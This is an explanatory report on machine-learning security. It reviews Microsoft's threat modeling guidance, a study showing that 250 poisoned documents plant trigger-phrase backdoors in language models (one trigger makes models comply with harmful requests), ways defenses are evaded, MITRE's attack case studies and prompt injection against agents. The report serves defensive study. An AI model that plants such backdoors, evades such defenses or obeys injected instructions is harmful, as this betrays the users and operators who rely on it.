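Microsoft's risk assessment framework of December 2021 gives a different impression. It adapts ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to each stage of building and running an AI system. For each control, it describes the objective, the threat and the recommended practice. It also includes a starter table of risks, which Microsoft advises organizations to replace with their own:

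| Attack | Impact | Likelihood and exploitability (same rating for both) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | High | Low |
| Inversion | High | Medium |
| Inference | Medium | Medium |
| Evasion (perturbation) | Medium | High |
| Extraction (model stealing) | Low | High |

Microsoft gives no evidence for these ratings. A threat can be both rare and hard to defend against, so the low likelihood rating does not contradict the guide. The low exploitability rating is harder to reconcile with the guide. Poisoning the training data may be difficult when a company uses its own sales records, but strangers can edit web pages that a company trains on.

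The best evidence on language models came later, from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

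The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

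Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller dataset. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results suggest that "low" is the wrong exploitability rating for language models trained on the open web. They give little evidence of how likely an attack is, because Souly and colleagues planted the documents themselves. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the safety training that companies normally apply before release, and Anthropic stresses that the backdoors were simple and low-stakes. The finding does not apply to every kind of poisoning. In the earlier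 warfarin experiments, where the aim was to spoil predictions generally, a higher percentage of malicious data did more damage.

### Which of the 2019 defenses held up

The guide suggests feature squeezing as a defense against perturbation. This method simplifies an input, for example by reducing the number of colors in an image, and compares the model's answers before and after. A large difference suggests that someone has tampered with the input. The guide does not mention that two years earlier, Warren He, James Wei and colleagues had shown in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that an attacker who knows about the squeezing can find small perturbations that get past it.

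Microsoft's advice to train on adversarial examples has lasted longer and still appears in the 2021 framework. The guide also cites certified defenses, which come with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can push a model's error above a certain level. The proof holds even if attackers change their methods, but only for the kind of perturbation it covers, so a guarantee against small changes to pixels does not protect against rotating the image.

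The guide suggests countering poisoning by rejecting training examples that make the model worse. This can catch indiscriminate attacks, but it could miss reports against a single newsletter, which would barely affect the filter's overall accuracy. The 2021 framework adds cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a dataset. They reveal tampering that happens after the team has approved the data, but not poison already in it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

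The guide's more ordinary measures have held up best: controlling access, limiting queries and recording where data come from. But Marshall and colleagues point out that an attacker who has built a copy of the model can test attacks on it offline, where query limits have no effect. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that patches for machine learning vulnerabilities often fix them only partly, and are expensive or significantly reduce performance.

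### Shostack's criticisms and the 2026 guidance

Adam Shostack, a threat modeling specialist formerly at Microsoft, reviewed the taxonomy and the guide in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed both and liked how they combined very general questions with very specific attacks, but the advice on trust boundaries puzzled him. He argued that training data had always crossed a boundary, so engineers needed only to track all their boundaries, not to see them differently. He is right about the theory, but the guide's practical contribution is to assume from the start that somebody has already corrupted the data.

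Shostack's best criticism is that the taxonomy lacks diagrams. In its example of an altered X-ray, the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched a hospital system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back into the clinical archive. The taxonomy is right if patients upload their own scans to an app, but without a diagram, readers cannot tell which system Siva Kumar and colleagues had in mind.

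Shostack also found very little about bias, and noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, which suggested to him that the authors had Tay in mind. He worried that so many review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modeling until just before release. He proposed asking "how will you know" that data are poisoned instead of "how would you know", so that teams discuss the problem while they can still change the design.

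Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, addresses several of these points, although it doesn't mention him. Under this guidance, threat modeling starts early and continues through the life of the product. Teams have to map the system as it really operates and consider bias and other harms that occur without an attacker, such as users trusting wrong answers.

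The guidance still treats outside data as suspect, as it did in 2019, but the focus has moved from training data to the prompt. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, which makes indirect prompt injection possible, so Microsoft treats the process that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. In 2019, the main worry about a malicious email would have been its effect on the next round of training.

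Teams now also begin with what they want to protect, including users' safety and trust, instead of a list of attacks. Three Intel researchers, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), had argued for this order a year earlier in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They reasoned that a team working from a list of attacks has to re-examine its product whenever someone invents a new attack, whereas a team that has recorded what an outsider could do to each asset can reuse that analysis. For the spam filter, the team would record that strangers can add to the training data but cannot read or rewrite the rest of it. The researchers were criticizing frameworks such as MITRE's, but their objection applies equally to a guide organized around 11 attacks. They recommend combining the two approaches, since a team still needs to know which attacks exist.

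Microsoft now also has teams rank threats by impact alone and use likelihood to decide how to respond, for example with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. Under this rule, poisoning would rank near the top of the 2021 table despite its low likelihood. Microsoft argues that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. That is a reason to count expected incidents instead of the chance per interaction, but a team could still rank threats by multiplying that count by impact. Ranking by impact alone offers little help to a team that has identified ten catastrophic threats and has time to work on only two.

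The recommended defenses now assume that the model will sometimes misinterpret its input or follow instructions from the wrong person. Teams limit the damage by giving the model as few tools as possible and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. Approval is a fragile safeguard, since Microsoft's own red team exploited it more consistently than any other weakness in agents.

Microsoft's current advice page for organizations, *Complete AI threat modeling*, still recommends the 2019 guide to teams whose generative AI applications handle sensitive data. The page also advises them to isolate outside input from the system's instructions, a precaution the guide does not include.

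## Attacks on working systems: the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and Counterfit

While Microsoft was writing guidance for its own engineers, some of the same people asked other organizations how they protected their machine learning systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 companies, non-profits and public bodies. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Microsoft cited the results when it released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in 2020 and Counterfit in 2021.

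### A survey of 28 organizations

Microsoft quotes a figure of 25 out of 28 organizations that lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the detailed results, three government organizations gave no satisfactory answer, and 22 of the other 25 lacked the tools. The larger number may count those three as unprepared. The share is almost the same either way, at 89% or 88%.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, which they were not, 22 such answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Ten of the 28 organizations were in cybersecurity, most were based in the United States or Europe, none were startups, and all had relatively mature machine learning programs. Organizations like these should be better prepared than average, so the survey probably does not exaggerate the general lack of preparation.

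Only five organizations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular software libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted these attacks.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which of the taxonomy's 11 attacks would hurt each organization most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, perhaps because of Tay's fame, followed by model stealing with six. Nobody chose supply chain attacks or the exploitation of software dependencies. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations.) These answers reflect people's fears rather than attacks they had experienced. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022)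 studied attacks that 139 practitioners had encountered and found nothing about an organization that predicted its exposure.

Microsoft's next two projects addressed two of the many research gaps listed in the 2020 paper. One was the need for a shared catalog of attacks, preferably built on a framework that security analysts already used. The other was the need for red teaming, in which an independent team attacks a system with permission. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that threat modeling deals with an attack's impact, while red teaming helps assess its likelihood.

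### The stages of an attack

Microsoft and MITRE modeled the Matrix's structure on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of the methods intruders use, so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a network, and a *technique* is a way of reaching that goal, such as logging in with a stolen password. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version covers 182 groups of attackers and has 227 techniques for attacks on organizations' networks.

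The taxonomy sorts attacks by type, so model stealing and perturbation are separate entries. An analyst who notices a burst of strange queries also needs to know what the attacker may do next. Microsoft found in its own work that attackers steal a model more as a step toward evading it than as an end in itself. This connection is easier to see in a catalog that follows an attack from start to finish.

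Two cases from MITRE's *Case Studies Page* show how this works. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers evaded an email filter made by Proofpoint. In the other case, Microsoft's Azure Red Team and Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team set out to disrupt one of Microsoft's internal services.

| Stage | Proofpoint's email filter | Microsoft's Azure service |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collected the scores that the filter wrote into email headers | Gathered information about the model |
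| Access | Needed only the scored emails | Used a valid account to find the model file and training data |
| Preparation | Trained a copy of the filter and searched it for emails that scored well | Searched offline for inputs that the model misread |
| Attack | Wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favorably | Sent those inputs to the running service |

Much of the useful defense lies outside the model. Proofpoint could have kept the scores out of its headers, and Microsoft could have restricted access to the model file. Defenders can do much less during the preparation stage, because the attacker works offline.

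The Azure team used an ordinary account to get the model itself, so its attack was white-box. MITRE does not report how many inputs the team needed or how badly it disrupted the service. More is known about the Proofpoint case, which has an entry in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. That entry seems to be the one Microsoft described as the first for a machine learning component in a commercial product.

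### Who carried out the early attacks

Microsoft described the Matrix as "grounded in real attacks on ML Systems". It went on to explain that the two organizations had checked that the methods worked against systems in real use. That is a weaker claim than that criminals were using them. An early version of the case studies page lists 11 cases, which fall into three groups by who was responsible:

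| Responsible | Cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors (3) | Tay; altered ransomware files uploaded to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal; fake video used to pass a face recognition check |
| Outside researchers (5) | Proofpoint's filter; Cylance's malware detector; commercial translation services; Clearview AI; GPT-2 |
| Microsoft's and MITRE's own testers (3) | The Azure service; a Microsoft product for running AI on local devices; a commercial face identification service |

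At most three of the 11 cases were malicious, and those three required little or no expertise in machine learning. In the Tay case, users typed messages to the chatbot. In the VirusTotal case, somebody used an existing tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file, and several security companies began to classify the variants as ransomware although most would not run. The motive is unknown, so this case may not have been malicious. In the third case, fraudsters animated photographs of their victims and fed the video to the face check in place of a live camera image.

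Two of the researchers' cases hardly count as attacks on machine learning. In one, Clearview AI, a face recognition company, had misconfigured a code repository so that anyone could register an account. A researcher who registered found passwords, software and 70,000 video samples. MITRE acknowledges that this involved no machine learning technique, but includes the case because somebody with the training data could then attack the model.

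In the GPT-2 case, researchers used public documentation and similar data to rebuild a language model that OpenAI was still withholding. MITRE calls this replication rather than extraction because a replica is generally less faithful to the original than an extracted model. MITRE asks contributors for cases that exploit a vulnerability, but it is hard to say which one the researchers exploited here.

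The page therefore supports Microsoft's narrower claim that such methods can work on commercial products, but it does not show that criminals often use them. Microsoft also reported "a notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but did not publish a count.

### When should a company worry?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not prioritized defenses against more sophisticated ones. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would affect the model's answer, and many academic attacks use it to find the most damaging change. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, had contributed to the Matrix for Microsoft, according to MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, so the disagreement is not simply between the framework's makers and outsiders.

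The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company with a detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

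A 2021 phishing competition showed why an attacker might not bother with more advanced methods. Teams had to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Academic papers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal also has to consider how long it takes.

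This evidence is limited because victims may not notice or report a subtle attack, and because one company's uncertain cases exclude any page that fooled its detector completely. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their paper for the lack of concrete evidence in the case of network intrusion detection systems.

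Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the question into a calculation. Suppose a model is right on a fraction A of ordinary inputs, and that a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. A version hardened against attacks loses z of that accuracy. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the hardened model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, hardening is worthwhile only when

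z < pA

If the original model is 95% accurate and one in every 100 inputs is an attack, the hardened model must be more than 94.05% accurate. This doesn't account for training the hardened model, which can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training the original.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then under the full version of the formula the hardened model can lose about 48 percentage points of accuracy before it does more harm overall than the original. Attacks may be that harmful to a bank, but probably not to a company that recommends films.

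Raff and colleagues applied their reasoning to eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE's collection. They thought the Proofpoint attack posed little risk because the company's product had other layers of detection that the researchers had not attacked. They saw little reason for anyone to steal the translation services, since the researchers had copied only one language pair and a competitor would have to repeat the work thousands of times. But they considered a hardened model one of the few workable defenses for Cylance, because home users could install the product and an attacker could therefore take it apart at leisure.

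They think the organizations with the most reason to worry are governments and their suppliers, banks and other high-value targets, and companies whose models other businesses build on. Other organizations can often do more by limiting who may query a model, checking a random sample of its answers or adding ordinary rules around it. They also consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company, which is doubtful for language models trained on the open web, since experiments have shown that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model.

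Prompt injection needs no gradients, because the attacker writes instructions in plain language. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. The detected attacks did not necessarily succeed, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Still, the figures suggest that attacks on AI can become common without becoming more mathematical, which fits the view that attackers prefer simple methods.

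### From the Matrix to MITRE ATLAS

According to the University of South Australia, MITRE, Microsoft and other partners renamed the Matrix ATLAS ("Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems") in 2021. The security company HiddenLayer dates the first release to June of that year. MITRE's *ATLAS* describes its contents more modestly than Microsoft had described the Matrix, as drawn from real-world observations and red-team demonstrations but also from "the state of the possible from academic research".

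In September 2025 MITRE began giving each technique in its catalog a maturity label, according to its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "realized" indicate stronger evidence, up to use in a real incident. Users can filter the catalog by these labels, so a company with little time can start with what attackers have already done.

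The labels in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describe the evidence for single steps of an attack, and give little information about how difficult a step is or how often a whole attack succeeds. Acquiring public datasets and models is labeled "realized", but an attacker who downloads a public dataset has not yet harmed anyone. Searching conference papers for useful information is labeled only "feasible", although anybody can do it.

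ATLAS had 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021). According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025, and 84 techniques by that November. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, so most of the stages an analyst has to watch are the same as in any intrusion. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

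Many recent additions concern AI agents. In autumn 2025 MITRE added agent techniques developed with the security company Zenity, along with a tactic for moving from one system to another inside an organization. In describing the tactic, MITRE warns that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

Microsoft still contributes to ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists it among 16 organizations that took part in a phase of work ending in April 2026. Five of the others are banks, which fits the advice about which organizations should worry. This phase produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

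### Counterfit and PyRIT

A company with a catalog of possible attacks still has to find out whether they would work on its own models. Microsoft had been writing separate attack scripts for individual models, and it combined them into Counterfit, a general tool that it released as open source.

Counterfit runs from the command line and contains few attacks of its own. It uses existing libraries, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, whose algorithms search for inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. A tester connects Counterfit to a model and chooses an attack, and the tool sends the queries. The tester does not need to know how the model works or where it runs. Microsoft based the commands on those of hacking tools such as Metasploit, which security testers already knew.

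Microsoft described three uses:

- **Testing:** a red team can try to evade or steal a model, and combine this with ordinary intrusion tools.
- **Scanning:** a company can run many attacks on many models, then repeat them after making repairs to measure progress.
- **Logging:** Counterfit records its attacks, so that engineers can study how a model failed.

Microsoft's red team routinely used Counterfit to replay techniques from the Matrix against the company's AI services. A clean scan offers only limited reassurance, because it shows that a model withstood a set of published algorithms, while the phishing study suggests that many attackers will try something cruder. The likelihood of an attack, which red teaming was supposed to assess, also depends on whether anyone wants to attack the model, and a scan cannot establish that.

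Microsoft updated Counterfit in December 2021, when it released its risk assessment framework. It is unclear whether the company still maintains the tool. For generative AI, Microsoft has replaced it with PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, released in 2024. A spam filter returns a score, so a program can easily tell whether an attack has worked. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and an attacker may take several messages to draw out a harmful reply. PyRIT lets testers script such conversations.

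PyRIT is still in active development. Version 1.1.0 came out on September 4, 2026, and the project had about 4,800 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub that November, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Several rivals had more, including Tencent's A.I.G with about 7,400, NVIDIA's garak with about 10,000 and Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, with about 27,000, though stars measure interest rather than use. MITRE is also moving into testing. It has code that imitates prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, and it plans to add plugins to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks.

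Microsoft has also enlisted more people to look for weaknesses that no tool yet covers. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the company's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve testing.
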